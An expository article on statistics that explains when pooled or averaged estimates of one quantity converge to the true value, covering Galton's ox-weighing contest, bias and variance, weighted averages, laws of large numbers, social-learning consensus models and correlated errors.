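# Pooling noisy estimates of one value: when the combined estimate converges to the truth

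## What is being combined, and what it means to converge

Pooling estimates means combining several imperfect estimates of one quantity into a single figure. Laboratories do it with repeated measurements, economists with forecasts of inflation, and investors with rival valuations of the same company. They pool estimates in the hope that the errors partly cancel. Whether the errors cancel enough for the pooled figure to approach the true value as more estimates are added depends on the kind of error.

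The best-known example is a competition at a cattle show in Plymouth, England. Visitors paid sixpence for a card on which to guess what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed (its head, hide and organs removed), and the best guesses won prizes. The organisers issued about 800 cards and later lent them to the statistician Francis Galton. Galton reported in *Vox Populi* (1907) that he had discarded 13 defective or illegible cards and taken the median, or middle, guess of the other 787. The median was 1207 lb, which was 9 lb (0.8 per cent) above the actual dressed weight of 1198 lb.

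All three of those figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found that the median guess was 1208 lb and that the organiser's letter gave the ox's weight as 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 lb, or 1197 lb. The median was therefore 11 lb too high. The wrong median and weight still circulate, for instance in Dietrich and List's *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026). Galton (1907), replying to a reader three weeks after the article, gave the mean of all the cards as 1197 lb, exactly the ox's weight. The individual guesses varied widely. The middle half ran from 1162 to 1236 lb, and the standard deviation was 61.9 lb.

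### The parts of an error

Write θ for the true value, the single quantity that all the estimates aim at, and $X_i$ for estimate number $i$. Then

$$X_i = \theta + b_i + e_i$$

Here $b_i$ is the bias, the average error if the same source made the estimate over and over, and $e_i$ is the random part of the error, which averages zero.

Suppose a butcher's guesses at the weight of the 1197 lb ox would average 1217 lb, so his bias is +20 lb. Suppose also that his random error is either −30 or +30 lb with equal chance, so he guesses 1187 or 1247 lb. His error variance, the average squared random error, is 900. Its square root, 30 lb, is his standard error, and its inverse, 1/900, is his precision. The mean squared error of any estimate is its squared bias plus its error variance, which here is 400 + 900 = 1300. Averaging the squares of his two possible misses, −10 and +50 lb, gives the same result: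 (100 + 2500)/2 = 1300.

Suppose a second butcher of the same kind also guesses, and we average the two guesses. If their random errors are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the other, the four combinations of errors are equally likely. The average of the two errors is then −30, 0, 0 or +30, and its variance is 450, half that of a single guess. Suppose instead that both men stood at the same bad angle, so that their random errors have the same sign three times out of four. That is a correlation of 0.5, and the variance falls only to 675. At a correlation of 1 it stays at 900, so adding the second guess doesn't reduce it at all. The bias is +20 lb in every case.

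Each competitor at Plymouth guessed only once, so nobody can separate a competitor's error into bias and noise, and the 61.9 lb includes both noise and differences between people's biases. This matters less for the pooled estimate, because one person's bias of +20 can offset another's of −20, leaving the average of the biases in the mean.

### Pools, weights and convergence

A pooled estimate is the single figure that a stated rule produces from the separate estimates. The median is one such rule, but most of the theory concerns weighted averages, in which each estimate gets a weight. The weights sum to one so that estimates which all agree pool to the figure they agree on. The formal version in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) also requires the weights to be non-negative and fixed in advance. For example, guesses of 1150, 1200 and 1250 lb pool to 1185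 lb with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and to 1200 lb with equal weights (the simple average).

Convergence is a property of a pooling rule applied to a growing number of estimates, so a single pooled figure cannot converge. The rule combines the first $n$ estimates into a pooled estimate $P_n$. The pooled estimate converges in probability to θ if, for any positive margin $m$, the chance that $P_n$ misses θ by more than $m$ falls to zero as $n$ grows. Statisticians also call such a rule consistent. The pooled estimate converges in mean square if its mean squared error falls to zero.

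Convergence in mean square implies convergence in probability, because the chance of an error larger than $m$ is at most the mean squared error divided by $m^2$ (Chebyshev's inequality). The converse can fail when rare errors are very large. Suppose a pooled estimate is exactly right except for a 1 in $n$ chance that a clerical slip puts it $n$ pounds too high. As $n$ grows, the chance of any error goes to zero, but the mean squared error is $n^2 \times 1/n = n$, which grows without limit.

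Averaging shrinks the random part of the error because independent errors have mixed signs, so their sum grows more slowly than their number. If each of $n$ independent errors has variance $\sigma^2$, their sum has variance $n\sigma^2$. Averaging divides the sum by $n$ and its variance by $n^2$, leaving $\sigma^2/n$. The standard error of a simple average is therefore $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

If we treat Galton's 787 cards as independent draws from a wide population of possible competitors, the standard error is 61.9/√787, or about 2.2 lb. With 100 cards it would have been 6.2 lb. Halving it to 1.1 lb would have taken four times as many cards, roughly 3150, and each further halving would again take four times as many.

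### Precise and wrong

For a simple average of independent estimates with equal error variance, the two parts combine as

$$\text{mean squared error} = \bar b^{\,2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\bar b$ is the average bias. Only the last term has an $n$ in it.

Suppose a thousand people all learned to judge cattle from the same out-of-date manual, and each guesses 25 lb too high on average, with a standard error of 20 lb. Their mean will be near 1222 lb, with a standard error of 0.6 lb. Someone who looked only at how closely they agree would put the ox between about 1221 and 1223 lb, but its true weight, 1197 lb, is about forty standard errors below the mean. Pooling ten guesses gives nearly all the benefit of pooling a thousand, because the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) is 32 lb for one guess, 25.8 lb for the average of ten, and 25.0 lb for the average of a thousand.

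This happens with careful measurements. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) describes how several experiments between 1935 and 1941 measured the speed of light by different methods and agreed closely. In 1942 the physicist Birge therefore recommended a value of 299,776 km/s, with an uncertainty of 4 km/s. Today's value is about 17 km/s higher, a difference of about four times the stated uncertainty.

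It also happened in a 2021 online survey, run through Facebook, that collected about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. A random sample of that size would have a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) reports that by May the survey's estimate was 17 percentage points above the official benchmark.

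### Stating the target

This arithmetic applies only if all the estimates are of the same θ, so the first step in any pooling task is to write down the quantity, date, unit and scale that define θ.

Galton's competitors had a clear target, the dressed weight of the ox. A visitor who guessed the live weight instead would have been hundreds of pounds too high, even with a perfect estimate of it. "Next year's inflation" is a vaguer target. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, asks separately about four measures of consumer prices. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022) study this survey in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*. They count forecasts of the same figure made in different quarters as separate contests, because forecasting a year ahead is harder than forecasting within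 the quarter itself. Units can cause problems too. Galton had to convert every card from hundredweights, quarters and pounds, and his mistake with the weight of the ox changed the measured error of the crowd.

When the target is a product of other quantities, the combined estimate can depend on whether one pools the factors or the product. Dietrich and List describe three experts who each estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, with each GDP estimate equal to the product of the other two. The average estimates of €103,000 per worker and 30 million workers multiply to €3,090 billion, but the average of the three GDP estimates is about €3,016 billion. Neither figure is a mistake, so a group that wants one number has to specify beforehand which quantities it is pooling.

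The combined estimate also depends on the scale used for averaging. The average of 100 and 400 is 250, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 200, their geometric mean. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change an average temperature, because the scales differ only by a shift and a constant factor. Taking logarithms can change the average because it isn't a conversion of that kind. The right scale is the one on which errors balance around the truth. In this example, 250 is the better answer if people are as likely to be 150 too high as 150 too low, and 200 is better if they are as likely to guess double the true value as half of it.

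More data will not bring the geometric mean and the ordinary mean together, because they converge to different values. Suppose the logarithms of the estimates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, centred on the logarithm of the true value θ. The geometric mean then converges to θ, while the ordinary mean converges to θ multiplied by $e^{s^2/2}$, by a formula in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020). When a typical error is a factor of two ($s = \ln 2$), that limit is 27 per cent too high.

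Estimates of unfamiliar quantities often have this shape. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* tested for it on 32 factual questions and found no significant departure for 84 per cent of them. Taking logarithms does not remove bias, however. In the data behind *Crowd control* (2020), the median logarithm of people's guesses was about 0.9 times the logarithm of the truth, so for a true value of one million the middle guess would be about 250,000. The choice of mean hardly matters for the ox, because the guesses spread by only about 5 per cent and the two means differ by a pound or two.

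### Typical, best and true

Accurate pooling of this kind is popularly called "the wisdom of crowds", a phrase people use for claims of very different strength. They may mean that the pooled estimate is more accurate than a typical estimate, that it is more accurate than the best estimate, or that it converges to the truth.

In one sense, the mean beats a typical estimate by plain algebra. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) sets out an identity due to the social scientist Scott Page, in which the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the truth is 200 and the estimates are 100 and 400, so their mean is 250. The individual squared errors average 25,000 and the variance is 22,500, which leaves 2,500, the squared error of the mean. Because variance is never negative, the squared error of the mean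 can never exceed the individuals' average squared error. This is true of any list of numbers, even made-up ones. It also holds when the estimates are biased. Davis-Stober and colleagues call a crowd wise if its pooled estimate has a smaller expected squared error than a member picked at random, so they could reanalyse a study of biased sports bettors and find a crowd that was wise but not particularly accurate.

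The identity also doesn't guarantee that the mean beats most of the individuals. If the truth is 100, nine people say 101 and one says 200, the mean is 110.9 and nine of the ten people are closer to the truth. Reia and Fontanari report a real case in which about 85 per cent of individuals beat the mean. Across 15,455 contests in the Philadelphia survey, Siqueira Neto and Fontanari found that the mean beat the majority of forecasters in 67 per cent. The mean ranks higher over several questions, because individuals who do well on one tend to do worse on another. *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, by Steinhardt and Jagadeesan, describes a forecasting class in which the mean beat 68 per cent of the students on a single question and 92 per cent over five.

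The combined estimate rarely beats the best individual estimate. The mean did so in 1.5 per cent of those contests and the median in 2.6 per cent. The introduction to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* repeats the myth that Galton's median beat every individual guess. One competitor wrote exactly 1197 on his card, and by Galton's own table about a tenth of the entries were closer than the median. Beating the best estimate is a harsh standard, because nobody knows which one is best until the result is in. The contest winners in the Philadelphia data had an average error of 15 per cent, against 20 per cent for the mean.

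Convergence to the truth is the strongest claim, and no single contest can establish it. Even if the population that Galton's competitors came from was right on average, a mean with a standard error of 2.2 lb would land within half a pound of the truth less than one time in five. So the exact match was partly luck, and an average bias of a few pounds is still consistent with the cards. The cards also came from a favourable crowd. A correspondent from Cornwall objected that most entrants in such competitions were butchers and farmers who judged cattle for a living. Galton thought many were not, but admitted that he had no facts to test this.

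The economists' forecasts are a better guide, and they make averaging look less effective. In the Philadelphia survey, a forecaster picked at random had an average error of about 22 per cent. The mean of the group, typically some 35 people, had an error of 20 per cent, well below the 31 per cent of a standard statistical forecasting model. If the forecasters' errors had been independent and free of bias, averaging 35 of them should have cut the error to roughly a sixth of its original size, but it reduced it by about a tenth.

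## When a weighted average converges to the true value

Averaging barely improved the economists' forecasts, so their errors cannot have been both unbiased and independent. When errors are independent, we can calculate the exact error of any weighted average and use it to derive the conditions for convergence.

### The error of a weighted average

Suppose estimate $i$ has bias $b_i$ and error variance $\sigma_i^2$ and gets the fixed weight $w_i$. Because the weights sum to one, the pooled estimate contains exactly one θ, and its error is

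$$P_n - \theta = \sum_i w_i b_i + \sum_i w_i e_i$$

To get the mean squared error, square this and average over repeated estimates. The product of the two sums averages zero, because each random error does. Squaring the sum of random errors gives terms $w_i^2 e_i^2$, which average $w_i^2\sigma_i^2$, and products of different people's errors, which average zero when the errors are independent (correlated errors would leave them in). Hence

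$$\text{mean squared error} = \Big(\sum_i w_i b_i\Big)^2 + \sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2$$

The butcher's estimate has a bias of +20 lb and an error variance of 900, and a farmer's has a bias of −10 lb and an error variance of 1600. Averaging them with equal weights gives a bias of 5 lb and a variance of 225 + 400 = 625, so the mean squared error is 650. The butcher's estimate alone has a mean squared error of 1300, and the farmer's has 1700.

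Neither part of the formula can be negative, so the pooled estimate converges in mean square exactly when both the pooled bias and the pooled variance shrink to zero. Individual people can still be biased. If their biases are independent draws from a population with mean $\beta$ and variance $\tau^2$, the simple average has a mean squared error of $\beta^2 + (\tau^2 + \sigma^2)/n$. As $n$ grows, differences between people's biases average out like noise, and only the population's average bias remains. This is why it was reasonable to compute the standard error from the whole 61.9 lb spread of Galton's cards, which includes both biases and noise.

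### From a small average error to a small chance of a large one

Chebyshev's inequality, which links the two kinds of convergence, has a short proof. Every miss of at least $m$ contributes a squared error of at least $m^2$. The mean squared error is therefore at least $m^2$ times the chance of such a miss, so

$$\Pr(|P_n - \theta| \ge m) \le \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{m^2}$$

Bingham (2021), in *The life, work and legacy of P. L. Chebyshev*, notes that Irénée-Jules Bienaymé proved Chebyshev's inequality fourteen years before Chebyshev's 1867 paper. A French journal printed Bienaymé's paper immediately before Chebyshev's, but the inequality became known by Chebyshev's name.

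The inequality holds for errors of any shape with a finite variance, and the price is that it asks for far more estimates than most pools need. Suppose each estimate of a company's worth has a standard error of 20 per cent, and a buyer wants the simple average to be within 5 per cent of the true value with 95 per cent probability. If the estimates are independent and unbiased, their average has a standard error of $20/\sqrt n$ per cent. The average of a few dozen independent errors is usually close to normal, and a normal error stays within 1.96 standard errors 95 per cent of the time. The buyer therefore needs

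$$1.96 \times \frac{20}{\sqrt n} \le 5, \qquad n \ge 61.5$$

which means 62 estimates. Halving the margin to 2.5 per cent raises the number to 246. Chebyshev's inequality, without the normal assumption, requires $400/(25n) \le 0.05$, or 320 estimates for the original margin.

The gap widens at higher confidence. *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers* (Seneta, 2013) revisits an example from Jacob Bernoulli, whose 1713 theorem was the first law of large numbers. Bernoulli wanted to know how many trials would put an observed proportion within 0.02 of its true value of 0.6, at odds of 1000 to 1. The exact answer is 6491, the normal approximation gives 6498, and Chebyshev's inequality gives about 600,000.

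Both calculations for the company assume no bias. If the estimates run 3 per cent too high on average, combining 62 of them gives a value within 5 per cent of the truth only about 78 per cent of the time, and the buyer needs 271 to get the same chance that 62 would give without bias. If they run 5 per cent too high on average, no number of estimates can raise the chance above one half.

### Letting every weight shrink

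For unbiased estimates, only the pooled variance $\sum w_i^2\sigma_i^2$ matters. Suppose the weights are non-negative and no estimate has an error variance above some ceiling $\sigma_{\max}^2$. Write $w_{\max}$ for the largest weight. Each $w_i^2$ is at most $w_{\max} w_i$, and the weights sum to one, so

$$\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2 \le \sigma_{\max}^2\, w_{\max}\sum_i w_i = \sigma_{\max}^2\, w_{\max}$$

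The pooled estimate therefore converges to the true value whenever the largest weight shrinks to zero, even if the weights are far from optimal. If no weight exceeds 1 per cent, the pooled estimate's standard error is at most a tenth of the worst source's.

If the error variances also stay above some positive number, the condition is necessary too. When one estimate's weight stays at 0.2, the error variance of the combined estimate is at least 4 per cent of that estimate's error variance, whatever the others contribute.

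The argument fails if some weights are negative, which does happen when errors are correlated. For example, if half of 10,000 independent estimates get a weight of 0.0101 and the other half get −0.0099, the weights sum to one and each is small. But their squares also sum to about one, so the pooled estimate is no more accurate than a single estimate.

A more common reason a weighted average fails to converge is that it keeps favouring the newest estimate. Suppose someone keeps a running estimate and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new one. The newest estimate always has a weight of 0.1, and the variance of the running estimate settles at $0.1/1.9$ of that of a single estimate. Even after a million estimates, the running estimate is only as accurate as the simple average of 19. This may be a reasonable tradeoff if θ changes over time, but it wastes almost all the data if θ is fixed.

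The opposite mistake is to favour the oldest figures too much. If successive estimates get raw weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, the total never exceeds 2, so the first estimate always keeps at least half of it. *Convergence of Weighted Averages of Independent Random Variables* (Jamison, Orey and Pruitt, 1965) shows that the weighted average does not converge to the true value when the total raw weight is finite, unless the estimates have no noise. If the total grows without limit and the newest estimate's share of it goes to zero, the average converges in probability. This result requires the errors to have the same distribution and a finite mean, but not a finite variance. *Laws of large numbers for weighted sums of independent random variables* (Avena and da Costa, 2020) extends it to weights that may be reset at every stage. For such errors, the average converges in probability if and only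 if the largest share of the total weight goes to zero.

These are weak laws, which concern each pooled figure separately. A strong law says that, with probability one, the whole sequence of pooled figures converges to θ. The clerical slip from before satisfies only the weak law if the chance of a slip at stage $n$ is 1/n, independently of earlier stages. Slips become rarer, so the sequence still converges to θ in probability. But the expected number of slips, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, is infinite, so with probability one they never stop and the sequence never settles on θ.

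For equal weights and identically distributed errors, the strong law holds if and only if the errors have a finite mean. *Extracting information from random data* (2016) proves this theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov's. Unequal weights need an extra condition. Jamison and colleagues count the estimates that, when they arrive, have at least $1/x$ of the total weight so far. The strong law holds for every error distribution with a finite mean if and only if this count grows at most in proportion to $x$. With equal weights, the $n$th estimate has a share of $1/n$ when it arrives, so the count is $x$.

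### Estimates that get worse

The assumption that error variances are bounded can fail in practice. Someone who collects estimates usually starts with the best-informed people and moves on to those who know less, so the error variance may rise without limit.

The best weights follow from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares. Write each $w_i$ as $(w_i\sigma_i)(1/\sigma_i)$. Then

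$$1 = \Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2\Big)\Big(\sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\Big)$$

so the pooled variance is at least $1/\sum(1/\sigma_i^2)$. The two sides are equal when $w_i$ is proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$. These are the inverse-variance weights, and with them the precision of the pool is the sum of the individual precisions. Olshevsky (2010), in *Efficient Information Aggregation Strategies for Distributed Control and Signal Processing*, points out that for normal errors the resulting average is also the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the observed estimates most probable.

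For the butcher and the farmer, the inverse-variance weights are 0.64 and 0.36, and they reduce the pooled variance from 625 to 576. But the mean squared error rises from 650 to about 661, because these weights favour the butcher, whose bias is larger. Inverse-variance weights are optimal only when the estimates are unbiased and their variances are known, and in practice the variances are seldom known.

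Some weighted average of unbiased estimates converges to θ in mean square if and only if the total precision, $\sum 1/\sigma_i^2$, grows without limit. If the total precision is finite and the errors are normal, no other pooling rule can converge either, because the inverse-variance average contains all the information about θ in the estimates.

The table shows how the variance of the pooled estimate depends on how quickly the individual estimates get noisier. In all three cases, the first estimate has an error variance of 1.

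| Error variance of estimate $i$ | Weights | 10 estimates | 100 | 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal (also the best) | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0 |
| $i$ | equal | 0.550 | 0.505 | 0.5005 | 0.5 |
| $i$ | inverse-variance | 0.341 | 0.193 | 0.134 | 0 |
| $i^2$ | equal | 3.85 | 33.8 | 334 | no limit |
| $i^2$ | inverse-variance | 0.645 | 0.612 | 0.608 | 0.608 |

When the variance of estimate $i$ is $i$, the simple average has variance $(n+1)/(2n)$, which approaches one half even though the largest weight, $1/n$, goes to zero. The total precision is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit but only about as fast as the logarithm of $n$. The inverse-variance weighted average therefore converges to the true value, but very slowly. It would take about 270 million of these estimates to match the precision of twenty estimates as good as the first one.

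When the variance of estimate $i$ is $i^2$, the total precision never exceeds $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.645$, so no weighted average can have a variance below $6/\pi^2 \approx 0.608$. The first ten estimates supply 94 per cent of that maximum precision. Each estimate after the first makes the simple average less accurate.

Adding one more independent, unbiased estimate to a simple average of $n$ such estimates reduces the variance of the average only if the new estimate's error variance is less than $(2 + 1/n)$ times the average variance of those already included. With inverse-variance weights, any additional independent, unbiased estimate reduces the variance, even if only slightly.

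Kolmogorov also gave a strong law for unequal variances. The simple average of independent, unbiased estimates settles on θ with probability one if

$$\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{i^2} < \infty$$

This allows the variances to grow like $i^{0.9}$, for example, although halving the pooled variance then takes about a thousand times as many estimates. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for convergence in probability, which also holds whenever $\sum\sigma_i^2/n^2$ goes to zero. *Mathematical Foundations of Probability Theory* (2018) gives the theorem with a general divisor $b_i$ in place of $i$, so it also covers weighted averages.

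Let $p_i = 1/\sigma_i^2$ be the precision of $X_i$, and let the divisor be the running total $W_i = p_1 + \dots + p_i$. The variance of $p_iX_i$ is $p_i$, so Kolmogorov's condition requires $\sum p_i/W_i^2$ to be finite. The first term is $1/W_1$, and each later term is at most $1/W_{i-1} - 1/W_i$. These differences telescope, so the whole sum is at most $2/W_1$. Inverse-variance weights therefore satisfy the condition whenever the total precision grows without limit, and the pooled estimate then converges in the strong sense too.

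### People who average one another's opinions

A group whose members talk to each other can pool their estimates without anyone collecting them or choosing the weights of the combined estimate. Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of such a group in 1974. Each person starts with an estimate and, in each round, replaces it with a weighted average of the current estimates of the people they listen to. If person $i$ gives person $j$ the weight $T_{ij}$ and $T$ is the matrix of these weights, the estimates after $t$ rounds are $T^t$ times the initial estimates.

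The opinions merge into one if everybody can be reached from everybody else through some chain of listeners and the network has no fixed rhythm. Two people who simply adopt each other's opinion in every round have such a rhythm, and they swap views for ever. The consensus is a weighted average of the initial estimates, $\sum s_i X_i$, and the weights $s_i$, called influences, satisfy

$$s_j = \sum_i s_i T_{ij}$$

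A person's influence is the total attention they get from others, with each listener's attention weighted by that listener's influence.

Suppose Ann listens equally to Bob and Carol, Bob listens only to Ann, and Carol listens only to Bob. Their influences on the consensus are 0.4 for Ann, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for Carol. If they start with estimates of 1150, 1200 and 1250 lb, they end up agreeing on 1190 lb, although the simple average is 1200 lb. If the initial estimates are equally good, the variance of the consensus is 0.36 times that of a single estimate, compared with 0.33 times for the simple average.

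Golub and Jackson (2009), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when this process leads large groups to the truth. They assumed independent, unbiased initial estimates on a bounded scale, with error variances above some floor. Under these conditions, the consensus converges to the true value as the group grows if and only if the most influential person's influence goes to zero. This is the vanishing-weight condition again, with each person's influence as their weight.

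It is hard to work out each person's influence from the network. If all ties are mutual and everyone gives equal weight to every neighbour, influence is proportional to the number of neighbours, so the average fails to converge to the true value only if one person keeps a fixed share of all the links as the group grows. In a group where everyone else listens only to one central person, who listens equally to everyone including himself, that person keeps just over half of the influence however large the group is.

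Attention needn't be that lopsided to do damage. Golub and Jackson describe a leader who keeps a weight of $1-\delta$ on his own opinion and spreads $\delta$ evenly over his followers, while each follower gives the leader $1-\varepsilon$ and keeps $\varepsilon$ for himself. The leader's influence is

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon+\delta}$$

which doesn't depend on the size of the group. If the followers give the leader only 10 per cent and he gives them 20 per cent in total, his influence is one third. With equally good initial estimates, a million followers then do no better than nine independent people. What matters is how much attention the leader gets relative to how much he pays.

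People can also gain influence indirectly. In another of their examples, people stand in a line, and each gives 80 per cent of the weight to the person in front and 20 per cent to the person behind. The first person gives themselves the 80 per cent, and the last gives themselves the 20 per cent. Nobody receives weight from more than two people, but the person at the head of a long line has an influence of 75 per cent.

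Golub and Jackson proved that the combined estimate converges to the truth if two conditions both hold. No small group may get vastly more attention from outsiders than it gives them, and small groups must give some minimum of attention to the bulk of society. These conditions are hard to check in a real network. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, gives an exact criterion for convergence, that no group of bounded size has a lasting influence on everyone else after some number of rounds. Golub finds it useful mainly for ruling out convergence. Sharp conditions that are also easy to interpret remain unknown.

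*Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) models people who give extra weight to neighbours with many connections. It finds that enough extra weight can prevent a society from finding the truth when it otherwise would have. Discounting well-connected neighbours has the reverse effect.

Quick agreement is no evidence of accuracy. If everyone copies one person, the group agrees at once, but its estimate has that person's error. If everyone instead gives 99 per cent of the weight to their own opinion and spreads the rest evenly over the others, the group takes hundreds of rounds to agree, but a large group agrees on nearly the right figure.

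A combined estimate can also converge to the truth without making the best use of the individual estimates. To make the best use of them, each person's influence would have to be proportional to the precision of their initial estimate, which would be a coincidence in most networks. Olshevsky describes a scheme that achieves this weighting in sensor networks. Each sensor passes on its precision, which is the inverse of its error variance, and its estimate multiplied by that precision. The sensors repeatedly average these two numbers separately, and linked sensors give each other equal weight, which keeps the totals unchanged. The ratio of the two averages tends to the inverse-variance weighted estimate at every sensor, even if links keep failing, as long as the network stays connected over time.

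### When people mishear

DeGroot's rule assumes that people hear one another perfectly. Banerjee and Compte (2023), in *Consensus and Disagreement*, add a small error to what each person hears, the same in every round. For example, someone might always take others to be slightly more optimistic than they are. Unless these errors happen to cancel exactly, repeated averaging drives opinions arbitrarily far from the truth. Someone who hears every opinion as slightly too high raises his own, his neighbours raise theirs in response, and he then hears those as higher still.

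Suppose 100 equally influential people judge the ox and replace their opinions completely in each round, and their hearing errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2 lb. The group's opinion then drifts by about 0.2 lb a round. This matters little after ten rounds, but after a thousand the group is about 200 lb off. A larger group drifts more slowly, so with a fixed number of rounds the crowd can still approach the truth. In Golub and Jackson's theorem, the conversation runs to its end before the group grows, and in that order even tiny hearing errors prevent the group from converging to the truth.

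People can stop the drift by giving their own first estimate some weight $m$ in each round. Banerjee and Compte show that one person doing this is enough to keep everyone's opinion from drifting without bound. But if $m$ is small, the accumulated error is large, with a variance of the order of the hearing-error variance divided by $m^2$. When people choose $m$ to make their own final opinions as accurate as possible, $m$ is of the order of the cube root of the ratio of the hearing-error variance to the variance of a first estimate. For example, if the hearing error is 3 per cent of the standard error of a first estimate, $m$ is of the order of 0.1.

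The drawback is that nobody converges to the truth, because each person's final opinion keeps at least the weight $m$ on their own first estimate, however large the group grows. Anyone who can collect the first estimates before any discussion and average them avoids both the drift and the undue influence of leaders.

Often that is impossible, because the information arrives only through a chain of retellings. *Rational Disagreement and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2023) studies a fully rational receiver of messages that can change or get lost on the way. If the receiver knows the error rates exactly, it learns the truth when the number of chains is above a sharp threshold and does not when the number is below it. If the receiver is even slightly unsure how often one kind of change happens relative to the other, it learns nothing from long chains, however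 many there are.

For example, suppose each retelling of a yes-or-no message has a 5 per cent chance of flipping it. After 50 retellings, 50.26 per cent of the chains deliver a yes if the original message was yes, and 49.74 per cent if it was no. A receiver who knows the rates exactly can tell these apart with well over 100,000 independent chains. But if the rates are really 5.1 per cent for a no turning into a yes and 4.9 per cent for the reverse, about 51 per cent of the chains deliver a yes whatever the original message was, and adding chains only makes the estimate of that 51 per cent more precise.

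## Shared errors that averaging does not remove

The formula for the error of a weighted average left out the products of different people's errors, which is right only if the errors are independent. People who estimate the same thing rarely err independently, because they read the same reports and learn the same methods. At Plymouth, they looked at the same ox in the same light. The product of two such errors is positive on average, and 100 estimates give 9,900 of these products but only 100 squared errors.

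### The floor under the average

Take $n$ unbiased estimates, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair of errors have the same correlation $\rho$. Each squared error then averages $\sigma^2$ and each product averages $\rho\sigma^2$. The square of the summed errors contains $n$ squares and $n(n-1)$ products, so the simple average $\bar X$ has the variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

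For the two butchers who stood at the same bad angle, $\sigma^2 = 900$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $n = 2$, so the variance of their average is $\rho\sigma^2 + (1-\rho)\sigma^2/n = 675$. As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the first doesn't change, so the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$.

This floor comes from a part of the error, $c$, that everyone shares and that has variance $\rho\sigma^2$. The rest of each error is a personal part $u_i$, which is independent of everyone else's and has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. As the number of estimates grows, averaging cancels the personal parts and the average converges to $\theta + c$. Changing the weights doesn't help, because weights that sum to one always leave all of $c$ in the pooled estimate. The median has the same problem, since raising every estimate by 10 lb raises the median by 10 lb.

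Nobody can find the shared error $c$ by looking at the estimates either, because their spread comes only from the personal parts of the errors. With 100 estimates and $\rho = 0.2$, the usual calculation (the standard deviation of the estimates divided by $\sqrt n$) gives a standard error of about $0.09\sigma$. The true standard error is $0.46\sigma$, about five times as large.

Large pools are sensitive to very small correlations between errors. The buyer who wanted a company's value to within 5 per cent, with 95 per cent probability, needed 62 independent estimates with standard errors of 20 per cent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.01, the buyer needs 158. If the correlation is above about 0.016, no number of estimates is enough. At 0.1, the average of even an unlimited number of estimates falls within 5 per cent of the true value only 57 per cent of the time.

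A convenient way to express the loss is the effective number of estimates, the number of independent and equally good estimates that would have the same variance. Setting $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ equal to the variance above gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

which approaches $1/\rho$ as $n$ grows.

| Correlation of every pair | 10 estimates are worth | 100 | 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
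| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The economists' forecasts behave as if $\rho$ were about 0.8, since averaging some 35 of them cut the typical error only from 22 to 20 per cent. (This counts any bias they share as correlation.)

The standard reference on these limits is Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They modelled sources whose errors have a joint distribution, mostly the multivariate normal, and concluded that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They called the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low". They also found that the value of one more source to a decision maker can drop quickly, and that even an unlimited number of sources can be worth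 much less than knowing the truth.

When errors are correlated, each further estimate adds less information, and the gain shrinks quickly. At a correlation of $\rho = 0.2$, the second estimate adds as much as 0.67 of an independent estimate, the tenth adds 0.11 and the hundredth adds 0.002. A buyer who pays the same fee for every valuation should therefore stop after the first few.

Negative correlations would raise the effective number above $n$, because one person's overestimate would tend to come with another's underestimate. Two people can have perfectly opposite errors, but this can't hold for every pair in a large group. If every pair had a correlation below $-1/(n-1)$, the variance of the average would be negative, which is impossible.

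### Clusters of similar estimates

In practice some pairs of estimates are more closely correlated than others. The variance of a simple average is then the average of all $n^2$ covariances, counting each error's variance as its covariance with itself. If no error variance exceeds $\sigma_{\max}^2$, the $n$ variances contribute at most $\sigma_{\max}^2/n$ in total, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. In that case, a simple average of unbiased estimates converges to the true value in mean square if and only if the average covariance across distinct pairs goes to zero, which can happen even when some pairs stay highly correlated.

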